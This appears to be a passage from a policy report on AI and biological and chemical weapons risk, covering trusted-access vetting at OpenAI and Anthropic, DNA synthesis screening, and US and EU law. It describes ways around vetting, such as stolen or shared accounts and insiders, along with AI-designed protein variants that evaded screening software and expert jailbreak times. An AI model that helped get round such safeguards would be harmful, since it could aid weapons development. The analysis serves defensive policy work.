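OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is both an application form and a detailed contract for organisations that want to use its general-purpose models in the life sciences. The applicant needs a verifiable identity, a verifiable connection to the organisation and the authority to apply on its behalf. The research has to fit the institution's mission, so a marine institute that wanted help with human viruses would need to justify its request. OpenAI can ask for further documents before approval and at any time afterwards.

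The form also covers the organisation's own controls, including a way to report misconduct, regular access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access.

Much of this depends on applicants telling the truth. A false answer is a breach of contract, which is a weak deterrent for someone planning a mass killing. The terms probably do more to prevent carelessness, because an institute that has to name a responsible person is more likely to have one.

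OpenAI can end access without a refund whenever it decides, "in its sole discretion", that this is necessary. The terms offer no appeal. They set no fixed renewal date, but the customer must report any material change in its answers for as long as it uses the programme.

Organisations apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's strongest biology model, which the company built for life sciences research. When the model launched in April as a preview for selected business customers, Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI would reserve it for organisations that work to improve human health, do legitimate research, and have strong security and governance. According to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organisations worldwide have been able to get it since 11 September.

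OpenAI also has a biodefence programme. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that people who prevent and detect biological threats need tools as powerful as the threats. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that the company covers the cost for selected developers working on early warning, diagnostics and vaccines.

| Programme | Who gets access | Models | Notable terms |
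|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's LSVP | Vetted life science organisations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, with looser biology safeguards | 30-day records by default for Mythos |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose research fits their mission | General-purpose models | Misuse reports within 24 hours; OpenAI can end access at its discretion |
| GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide | A specialised biology model | At launch, a focus on human health and strong security |
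| Rosalind Biodefense | Selected developers and government partners | GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI pays |

It is unclear whether Google offers vetted scientists access to Gemini without its usual biology safeguards. Google didn't present its two nearest equivalents as ways to get such access. In 2025 it gave research organisations early access to its AI co-scientist, a research assistant built on Gemini, through a "trusted tester" programme. Google DeepMind also supplies the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, to academics who apply for non-commercial use.

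### What evidence about a person adds

A classifier can only analyze text, but a reviewer can also look up an applicant's publications, phone the employer and ask who pays for the work. Many research institutions have a biosafety committee, which reviews risky experiments before they start. A letter from the committee shows that people who know the laboratory have examined the project, and the reviewer can call the committee to check that the letter is real.

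This evidence lets a developer relax its classifier. In the invented classifier example earlier, 10 in every 1,000,000 biology conversations were harmful. Suppose vetting admits 90% of honest biologists and 10% of people who mean harm, and that everyone holds as many conversations as before. About 1.1 in every million conversations among the admitted users would then be harmful.

At its middle cut-off, the invented classifier missed 5% of harmful conversations, or 0.5 per million conversations overall. For vetted users, the developer could move to the high cut-off, which misses 30% of harmful conversations, and still miss fewer per million, about 0.33. False alarms would fall from 10,000 per million to 1,000.

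The example makes vetting look better than it would be in practice. Virologists ask more borderline questions than the public does, so they would set off more false alarms at any cut-off. Attackers who can pass a background check are probably more capable than those who can't, which makes each missed conversation more dangerous.

Removing the blocks altogether would require much stricter vetting. The classifier would no longer stop any harmful conversations, so to stay at 0.5 per million, the developer would have to turn away about 95% of would-be attackers instead of 90%. The developer would find it very hard to show that it had done this, because hardly any real attackers apply.

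### People who pass and still cause harm

The simplest way around vetting is to use the account of someone who has passed it. Anthropic limits the damage somewhat by granting the extra abilities only to certain workspaces, so a stolen login from elsewhere in the organisation wouldn't carry them. Its troubleshooting advice also mentions sign-in sessions and access tokens that expire, so some stolen credentials should stop working after a while. But contractors who gained an unprotected route to Mythos Preview for two weeks showed that even brief access can matter.

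Account sharing is harder to prevent than account theft because two colleagues can use one login without a break-in to detect. A limit on the number of users gives them a reason to share. The second person may be a harmless student whom the administrator has not added. Monitoring would need to pick up signs such as the same account being used in two cities at once, and even those can have innocent explanations.

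Insiders are a more serious problem because their credentials are real. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior researcher at the US Army's biodefence institute, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was someone a trusted access programme would probably have admitted.

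OpenAI requires a named person to watch for insider threats. Colleagues may notice odd hours, unexplained experiments or a personal crisis that an AI developer can't see. But the requirement does nothing if the named person is the insider, or if the whole institution is concealing what it is working towards.

In that last case the applicants may be honest, as many scientists in the Soviet weapons programme were, and their publications, employer and biosafety approval would support their applications. Checking that a project fits the institution's mission does not help if the stated mission is a cover. Governments know much more than companies about front organisations, which is a good reason for Anthropic to work with the US government. That arrangement also gives the government some influence over which foreign laboratories get the best models.

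### The select agent rules

The United States already vets people who work with dangerous pathogens. Its select agent rules, which Congress greatly strengthened after the 2001 attacks, cover a list of pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. A laboratory that keeps any of them has to register, appoint a responsible official, accept inspections and record who has access. Before anyone gets access, the FBI carries out a security risk assessment, checking them against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Approval lasts at most three years. For the most dangerous items on the list, the laboratory also has to judge each person's suitability before giving them access and keep watching for problems afterwards.

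AI developers have copied some of the select agent rules. OpenAI's named lead resembles the responsible official, and grants of access that expire work like the three-year limit. But a company can't search the FBI's records or send someone to prison for lying on a form. The select agent rules also define in law who may not have access, and they let people appeal if the government turns them down, while the terms of OpenAI's programme give rejected scientists no comparable right.

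The select agent rules are fairly narrow, because a biologist who works only with unlisted organisms needs no approval. Anthropic's restrictions on Fable cover all of virology, toxicology and molecular design. Vetting everyone in those fields would involve many more people, so a check that is tolerable for a few high-security laboratories could become a large burden on biology.

There is some evidence of what the pathogen rules cost. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the rules changed. The field grew and attracted new researchers, but the research money spent per paper rose two- to fivefold. Some of that increase may come from the large increase in biodefence funding after 2001, which would have raised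 spending per paper even without new rules. Controlled access to AI should cost far less because it needs no locked rooms or guards.

Developers could save time by accepting existing approvals. A researcher whom the FBI has cleared to work with a listed virus has passed a stricter check than a company can run. But this would mostly help established American laboratories, which already have the least trouble getting access.

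### Who has trouble getting in

Scientists who are not given access could fall far behind those who are. The biodefence blogger mattsbiodefense (2026), in *Five Things*, describes a test in which general biologists using Mythos matched specialists and did an estimated 72.5 working days of analysis in 16 hours. Few laboratories would see gains that large in ordinary work, but even a small fraction of them would give approved teams a large advantage over their competitors.

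Independent researchers have the most difficulty getting access, because both companies give it to organisations and OpenAI limits its programme to work that an institution has authorised. A biologist between jobs has the same expertise as before but no employer to vouch for her. Students in well-run laboratories are better off, since OpenAI's approved uses include supervised education, but a talented student can't get access if the supervisor doesn't want to deal with the forms.

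Small companies can apply, but the conditions suit large ones. OpenAI's examples of insider controls include dividing sensitive duties between people, which is difficult in a firm of three. Customers must also cover OpenAI's costs if their access is used in a way that violates the terms and a third party makes a claim over it. This could include use by someone who stole the account. A start-up may lack the lawyers a pharmaceutical company would use to assess that risk, and may have to accept it or go without access.

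Delays in vetting affect all applicants. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with most biology blocked, and it reported its first enrolled participants eleven weeks later. Since then it has released a new version about every two months, so if an application took three months, a newer version could replace the model that prompted it before the process finished. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by giving organisations with access to GPT-Rosalind each new version as it comes out.

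Expiring access grants can also make published research harder to repeat. IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any switch to a weaker model. But another laboratory may still be unable to rerun the analysis without a grant of its own.

A scientist's country of residence can matter more than anything on the form. Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which gives out free credits, excludes legal residents of Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria, among other places. That rule isn't part of the LSVP, but Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in several of these countries, so good references are unlikely to help a biologist in Shanghai.

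Governments can restrict access further. US export controls in June required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as DIGIT reported. Many American laboratories depend on foreign doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, so a rule based on nationality can allow some members of a team to use a model and exclude others. When the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, a set of US organisations regained access first.

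### Companies that decide who may do research

Some criteria concern the value of the research as well as its safety. OpenAI's original conditions for GPT-Rosalind favoured organisations that work to improve human health. A plant scientist or someone who studies frog evolution could be safe to admit and still not fit. Projects that receive one of Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* may also be eligible for exemptions from its biology classifiers. Rare diseases are a good cause, but a researcher's choice of disease is weak evidence of whether she is dangerous. It would be fairer to decide on safety first and give out funding separately.

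*Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic also does its own biology research, having started a drug development effort in June and opened a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. Applicants may therefore have to describe unpublished plans to a company that has its own research interests and keeps their conversations for 30 days by default. Anthropic says it is not competing with pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies, and its drug effort is meant for diseases that the industry neglects. There is no sign that it has used an applicant's ideas or turned anyone down to protect its own work. Even so, Anthropic could easily separate the staff who review applications from the staff who do research, and say publicly that it has done so.

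The developers defend vetting mainly by arguing that the alternative is worse. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical or biological weapons programmes, and says it is committed to giving legitimate biologists safe access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which describes access for selected institutions, calls the company's approach conservative and accepts that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

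This is a good argument for having a programme. If the companies are right about the danger, they would not have given everyone unrestricted access anyway, and six months of wider access is better for a scientist than none. The argument is much weaker as a defence of the particular terms. A developer that worries a great deal about pandemics could still explain its refusals, let an outside panel hear appeals, and accept a reference from a former supervisor instead of an employer.

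### Measuring whether vetting works

Neither company seems to have published how many biologists have applied, how many it turned down or removed, or how long a decision takes. Anthropic said it was extending Project Glasswing, its programme for cyberdefenders, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. It could presumably release a similar figure for biology without helping an attacker. The government agencies that run the select agent programme publish annual counts of registered laboratories, security assessments and reported losses.

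GovAI has called for evaluations of trusted access programmes. Evaluators could answer many questions about fairness with simple counts, especially if developers broke them down by country and type of applicant. If the median wait were ten days for universities and sixty for small firms, the firms would have a strong complaint. A low approval rate would be harder to interpret, since it could result from strict vetting, many poor applications or a form that applicants misunderstand.

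To test whether vetting keeps dangerous people out, which counts can't show, a developer could hire specialists to apply under false pretences. Some would claim to work at invented institutes, and others would use real credentials but describe a misleading project. The second group matters more, because a phone call can expose a fake institute but not a real scientist's hidden purpose. The developer should also include honest applicants with unusual backgrounds, such as a retired virologist or a community laboratory, because otherwise it could get a perfect score by admitting only famous universities.

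## Controls on genes, chemicals and nuclear material

Someone who deceives a vetting programme or downloads an open-weight model still has only text, and making a weapon also takes materials, equipment, a place to work and practical skill. Governments and suppliers control some of these, and their controls work the same way whether the advice came from Claude, an open model or a library. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that pathogens and toxins can already cause harm without AI, so policymakers need measures that work against biological threats from any source.

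### Scarce materials and scarce skills

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and only states have ever produced enough of either. Even a model that explained everything about weapon design would not give anyone the material. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must account for their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), notes that US law also classifies certain nuclear information from the moment it exists, and that no such rule covers biology.

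Radiological weapons need a strong radioactive source. Hospitals and factories use these sources for jobs such as cancer treatment and sterilisation, so they are in many more places than weapons-grade uranium. Regulators license the owners and track the more dangerous sources.

The main controls on chemical weapons apply to precursors, the chemicals used to make the finished agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals of concern into three lists, and its members must declare certain plants and admit inspectors. The Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, coordinates export licensing for a longer list. Many precursors have ordinary industrial uses, so regulators have to look for unusual buyers or quantities rather than ban them.

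Biological materials are the hardest to guard. Pathogens exist in nature and reproduce, so limiting the quantity someone can buy achieves little. Vaccine laboratories also use much of the same equipment as weapons laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Much of the protection has come from the difficulty of the work, which a better language model might reduce.

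| Weapon | Main obstacle | Main controls | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Inspections, guards, export controls, secrecy | States with their own plants |
| Radiological | A strong radioactive source | Licences and tracking | Many ordinary owners |
| Chemical | Precursors and the skill to use them | Treaty inspections, export lists | Everyday industrial uses |
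| Biological | Practical skill | Pathogen rules, DNA screening | Material that reproduces, and suppliers that don't screen |

Two groups that tried both chemical and biological weapons had far more success with chemical ones. Sørensen (2026), in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, recounts that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attempted at least six biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, all of which failed even though the cult had money, laboratories and trained scientists. It then attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin. Islamic State spent more than $10 million a year on chemical and biological weapons and carried out dozens of chemical attacks, but never had a usable biological weapon. Both cases predate modern chatbots, so they don't show how much difference AI makes, but they are a good reason for evaluators to give chemical risks more attention.

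### How a supplier checks a DNA order

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. In synthesis screening, software compares the sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the supplier verifies the customer's identity.

If neither check finds a problem, the supplier fills the order. If the software finds a match, an employee reviews it and may ask what the DNA is for. A vaccine laboratory might send its biosafety approval and receive the order a few days late. If the customer has no good explanation, the supplier can refuse and report the order.

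Screening has an advantage over a chatbot classifier because the supplier examines the DNA itself, not just the customer's account of it. The supplier also has time for a person to investigate, while chatbot users expect an answer in seconds.

Screening's main limitation is that it also relies on comparison with known threats. In 2017, Canadian researchers who wanted a safer smallpox vaccine rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus using DNA from a company that screened its orders against lists of regulated pathogens. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the government to require software that predicts what a sequence does, so that suppliers could recognise threats that aren't on any list, including new designs. A prediction is less certain than a match and would probably cause more false alarms, so the software makes more sense as an addition to the lists than as a replacement.

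Benchtop synthesizers let buyers print DNA in their own laboratories without a supplier's check, unless the manufacturer builds a check into the machine. US export controls apply only to the most capable models, so most benchtop machines on sale are not covered.

### Tests of screening software and of suppliers

In October 2025, a Microsoft team reported in *Science* that AI-designed variants of toxins and other dangerous proteins could get past screening software. The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. It alerted the software's developers and delayed publication until they had fixes. The updated programs caught an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

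Longterm Wiki (2026) summarises this result too broadly by saying that screening catches 97% of threats. The figure covers one kind of disguised sequence, and only the variants that a computer model rated most likely to work. It also doesn't measure how well suppliers check their customers.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a follow-up test of the four repaired tools on shorter pieces of DNA. Two robustly detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the chemical "letters" of DNA, and the other two improved after upgrades. This is encouraging because the newest American rules also start at 50 nucleotides, but Horvitz still considers it urgent to develop other approaches.

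Suppliers have done much worse than the software. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised orders for pieces of a historical pandemic virus, a detection rate of about 5%. The orders differed from Microsoft's, so the rates aren't directly comparable, and some suppliers may have improved since. But screening software can only catch an order if the supplier runs it, keeps it up to date and acts on the result.

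### The law in the United States

The US government first issued guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders in 2010, and compliance was voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the Biden administration's 2024 framework, which required researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders as a condition of federal funding. In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing agencies to revise or replace the framework, and screening policy remained uncertain for the next 18 months.

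The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains the terms. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers must block any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

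The new policy is stricter than the old framework in two ways. Suppliers previously vouched for themselves, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test them and their software. Violators can also lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

The policy still doesn't cover a company or individual who buys DNA with private money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by *Science*, describes other gaps that several biosecurity experts pointed out. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought that an attacker could get around the minimum length. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old benchtop machines but doesn't require them to. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted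 that NIST would get enough money for the work it must do in a short time.

Congress could close the largest gap by making screening mandatory for every supplier. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in January, would cover everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States. The government would audit suppliers and send them test orders at random intervals. A court could fine a company up to $750,000 for breaking the rules. The bill would also create a system to detect dangerous orders split among several suppliers, which no single supplier could detect.

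NTI wants Congress to merge this bill with a similar House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. The proposal has unusually wide support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and American DNA manufacturers. AI companies have an obvious reason to sign, since the rules would reduce the harm their models could do and DNA suppliers would do the work. The manufacturers' support is more informative because they would have to pay to comply with the rules.

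### Britain and the European Union

In October 2024, Britain published screening guidance that asks suppliers to check orders and customers but doesn't legally require it. The European Commission has gone further by including screening in a proposed biotechnology law, as ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, noted in January. The proposal can't bind suppliers until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, and it is unclear when its requirements would take effect.

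American rules could affect foreign suppliers before European rules do. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that these suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the US market. This incentive should work for large exporters, but a supplier with no American customers would have little to lose by ignoring the rules.

### Suppliers that don't screen

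A few suppliers without checks can undo much of the benefit of screening elsewhere. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose that more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers by 2030. If exactly 80% did, and they caught 97% of dangerous orders, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have about a 78% chance of getting caught (0.80 × 0.97). But one who knew which suppliers didn't screen could order from them with almost no chance of getting caught.

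For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers might fill a dangerous order. The American policy makes that difficult because funded researchers need to know which suppliers are certified, so an attacker can probably find out which aren't. A law covering every supplier would largely solve this problem within the United States.

Suppliers that serve only private customers have little commercial reason to screen orders, because they have to compete with companies that skip the cost. That cost may also become more noticeable if gene prices fall, since a $5 check adds 1% to the cost of a $500 gene but 10% to that of a $50 one. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest compensating suppliers through subsidies or tax refunds, which seems reasonable because screening mostly protects other people.

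Esvelt expects the new policy to create a great deal of work for universities' biosafety officers. Questions about an order can also delay an experiment, even when the scientist has done nothing unusual. The Senate bill would let suppliers offer faster reviews to institutions with a good record and exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. These measures would help most scientists, but as with access to AI models, a new company or an independent researcher would find it harder to qualify for the faster reviews.

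### Denmark's assessment of the biological threat

Denmark's Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness updated its national threat assessment in June 2026, for the first time since 2020. According to Sørensen, it concludes that AI gives a limited advantage to people without professional training but a significant one to competent people, especially in developing new weapons. AI tools can help a trained scientist predict the effect of a genetic change before doing any laboratory work. The centre thinks the risk depends increasingly on people's intentions and less on technical limits.

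The finding about trained scientists fits the cases Anthropic published, all of which involved trained scientists. The finding about beginners is less well supported. The assessment cites a 2023 classroom exercise and RAND's 2024 planning study, which both used much older models, and the larger Active Site trial didn't settle the question either.

If the Danish centre is right, DNA screening has to work against people who have good reasons to order DNA and belong to real institutions. A customer check will rarely stop them, so more depends on the sequence check. The centre also considers voluntary participation a weakness of screening. Unlike most countries' laws, Danish law covers some knowledge and skills as well as materials. A researcher who develops certain dual-use techniques has to ask the authorities whether the work needs a licence.

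People who lack laboratory skills can also hire cloud laboratories, which use staff and robots to carry out experiments that clients design remotely. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that these laboratories have no uniform duty to screen clients or experiments, and that US biosafety requirements apply to them only if they receive federal money. A cloud laboratory could therefore give a beginner some of the help that chatbots struggled to give in the trials. It could also become a useful checkpoint, because its staff can examine the whole experiment before running it.

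### Several defences at once

A RAND report published in August 2026 proposes nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks. Owens (2026) writes in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that they aim to restrict access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse and deter attackers. Steph Guerra (2026), the report's lead author, argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* for building these defenses before anyone has shown that an AI-enabled weapon works.

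The RAND team sorted possible attackers into six groups, from individuals with few resources to states nearly as advanced as the United States. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the team concludes that denying information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments must rely mostly on deterrence against a state.

Suppose an attacker has to get past an AI developer, a DNA supplier and an equipment seller, and each stops 70% of lone beginners. If the three controls fail independently, only 2.7% of beginners get past them all (0.3³). If each stops 10% of state programmes, 73% get past (0.9³). A state can also avoid the controls entirely by making its own DNA and running its own models. The 2.7% figure is probably too low, because the failures aren't independent. For example, the same false credentials might deceive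 both the AI developer and the DNA supplier.

A state is easier to deter than an ideologically driven group because it has a territory and a government that others can punish. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore want better ways to trace an outbreak to its source, along with faster detection and vaccine development, so that a state would expect an attack to achieve little. Preparedness also helps against natural epidemics, so it is worthwhile even if no attack comes. Ideologically driven groups may not fear retaliation, but they are easier to disrupt, according to the RAND report.

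The report also proposes that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies pool their warning signs. Suppose classifiers flag 10,000 harmless users and 10 dangerous ones. If one in 1,000 of the harmless users and half of the dangerous ones also place a DNA order that a supplier questions, comparing the two lists leaves 15 people to investigate, five of them dangerous. In practice, more harmless people would appear on both lists, since a virologist is likely to be flagged by both the classifier and the supplier. Companies would also have to share customers' records, so the threshold for comparing them should be high.

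Some specialists think the debate exaggerates the danger. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that discussion of CBRN weapons has become fantastical. RAND's report is open to some of this criticism, because it considers only events at least about ten times as bad as COVID-19, and no deliberate biological attack has come close to that. But the case for DNA screening doesn't depend on such extreme events, because screening could also stop a much smaller attack.

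Access restrictions also hinder science. Guerra told Owens that biological data are open because people use them "for discovery and saving lives", and she would limit access only to the data most susceptible to misuse. Restricting those data is better than restricting whole fields such as virology, although someone still has to decide which data qualify.

The hardest of RAND's measures would take more than four years to build, and several would be less effective if the United States acted alone. Protection over the next few years will therefore depend largely on existing controls. The quickest improvement is probably to make every DNA supplier use the screening software that the better ones already have.

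## Legal duties and outside checks on developers' claims

AI developers in the United States face no test comparable to the NIST testing that DNA suppliers will have to accept if they want American certification. They mostly choose their own measurements, judge the results themselves and decide how much to publish. Laws in the European Union and California now require them to disclose some of this, and a New York law will do the same from January. Outsiders can still check only a small part of what developers claim about weapons risk.

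### What the laws require

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models came into force on 2 August 2025 (CMS, *Could biological AI slip through the regulatory gap?*, 2025). The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

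Developers can rely on the safety and security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice to meet their duties under the EU AI Act, according to the European Commission (2025). Those who sign the chapter must assess whether each model could enable a CBRN attack or accident. They must also give the EU's AI Office a full report before release and bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The public gets a summary at most. A developer can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but then has to show that it complies in some other way.

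The AI Office couldn't punish anyone who ignored these duties during the first year. Enterprise DNA reports that its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand access to a model, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Four months is too short to tell how strictly they will use these powers.

CMS also points out that specialised biological models may fall outside the rules, because the Commission's guidelines concentrate on models that generate language, images and similar content. This matters because these biological models can't refuse a request.

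California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "catastrophic risk", which includes the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law excludes information that people can already get in much the same form elsewhere, which is a rough version of the idea of uplift. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require them to use any.

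New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers less time to report incidents and sets up a state office to oversee developers.

| Law | In force | Duties to the government | Duties to the public | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for developers that sign the Code | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Full model report before release; serious incidents | A summary where needed | Required, with exceptions |
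| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Incidents within 15 days; summaries of risk from internal use | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Developers must disclose their role |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Incidents within 72 hours | Much as in California | Much as in California |

The incident rules in the two American laws cover less than they appear to. California generally requires developers to report a weapons-related incident only after a catastrophic risk has caused harm. No one is known to have been hurt when Anthropic's biology classifiers failed to run on its contractor platforms, so the company probably wouldn't have had to report that failure as an incident. A regulator would learn much more from near misses like this one, since they should be far more common than disasters.

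Congress could still override the state laws. A bipartisan bill would suspend conflicting state rules for three years, but Enterprise DNA reports that it has stalled in the House.

### GovAI's study of the European rules

The Code leaves developers a lot of discretion over how they evaluate biological risk and what they tell the AI Office. On 19 October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* identified three resulting problems.

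Evaluations are hard to compare because developers use different methods, human baselines and report formats. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that question benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's published biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They were the only type whose results outsiders could clearly interpret, because the developers described the others in too little detail. Reports on safeguards varied even more. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published decent evidence that their classifiers were robust, while xAI wrote that it had "deployed filters" without explaining what they were.

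Developers also concentrate on testing the version that ordinary customers get. GovAI wants them to give the same attention to trusted access programmes. This seems right, because a low rate of successful attacks on a public product is no evidence about a version without the classifier.

The AI Office also can't easily see how a developer watches for new signs of biological risk after a release, who inside the company hears about them, or what the company then does. Yet safeguards can change within weeks, as SecureBio's repeated *BioTIER* tests showed.

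GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five. Developers should:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access;
- set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for the period after release;
- report how well their safeguards work and how well they resist attack;
- link each capability threshold to a named response;
- report biological uplift in a standard format.

The last of these would be the easiest to adopt because a format already exists. After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed *STREAM*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. A standard format would let readers see when two developers had measured different things, though it wouldn't make the tests themselves alike.

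Linking thresholds to responses is a good idea, but the developer can move the thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers. By August 2026, The Next Web reports, it covered models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The company says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new definition. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but an auditor who checked only whether the company had followed its own policy would find nothing wrong, so regulators should also review changes to the thresholds.

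Some of the recommendations would require the AI Office to issue new guidance or revise the Code. The Office is also paying for tests of its own. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it had joined a consortium, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, that will monitor CBRN risks for the Office. GovAI is also a member, so it has an interest in how much evaluation the Office asks for, though this doesn't make its criticisms wrong. Few organisations can do this work, and the same ones tend to advise the regulator, test the models and propose the standards.

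### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The arrangement began under the Biden administration, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute.

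CAISI seems to have published very little about biology from these tests, though it has commissioned biological threat evaluations from SecureBio. In its best-known public result on safeguards, CAISI reported in September 2025 that a version of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. This result shows how well the models resist a known attack, but it doesn't show how much any of them could help with a weapon.

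The UK AI Security Institute has been more open. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, summarises the institute's 2025 findings. Frontier models scored above expert baselines on various biology and chemistry tests and beat experts at some kinds of troubleshooting. In one study, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for work with viruses, compared with people using only the internet.

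The odds ratio makes the effect look larger than it is to most readers. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34% of the model group did, which is 3.4 times the share and still a big gain. But the gain is in written work, and CSIS contrasts it with the Active Site trial, which found no significant effect on how many people finished the laboratory work.

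The institute also publishes figures on safeguards, which are rarer. Its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than seven hours in the newer one. This roughly 40-fold increase in effort is real progress and will stop many casual attackers, but the experts still found weaknesses in every system they tested. Seven hours is also less than a day's work for a specialist, though most would-be attackers are far less skilled at this than the institute's staff.

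Both institutes depend on developers' cooperation. A company that disliked the results could give them less time with its next model or less access to it. This may make the institutes cautious about what they publish, though there is no good public evidence on whether it does.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about cybersecurity and doesn't mention biology, chemistry or CBRN weapons. It instructs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

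Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order prohibits using this provision to create a licence or any other compulsory approval.

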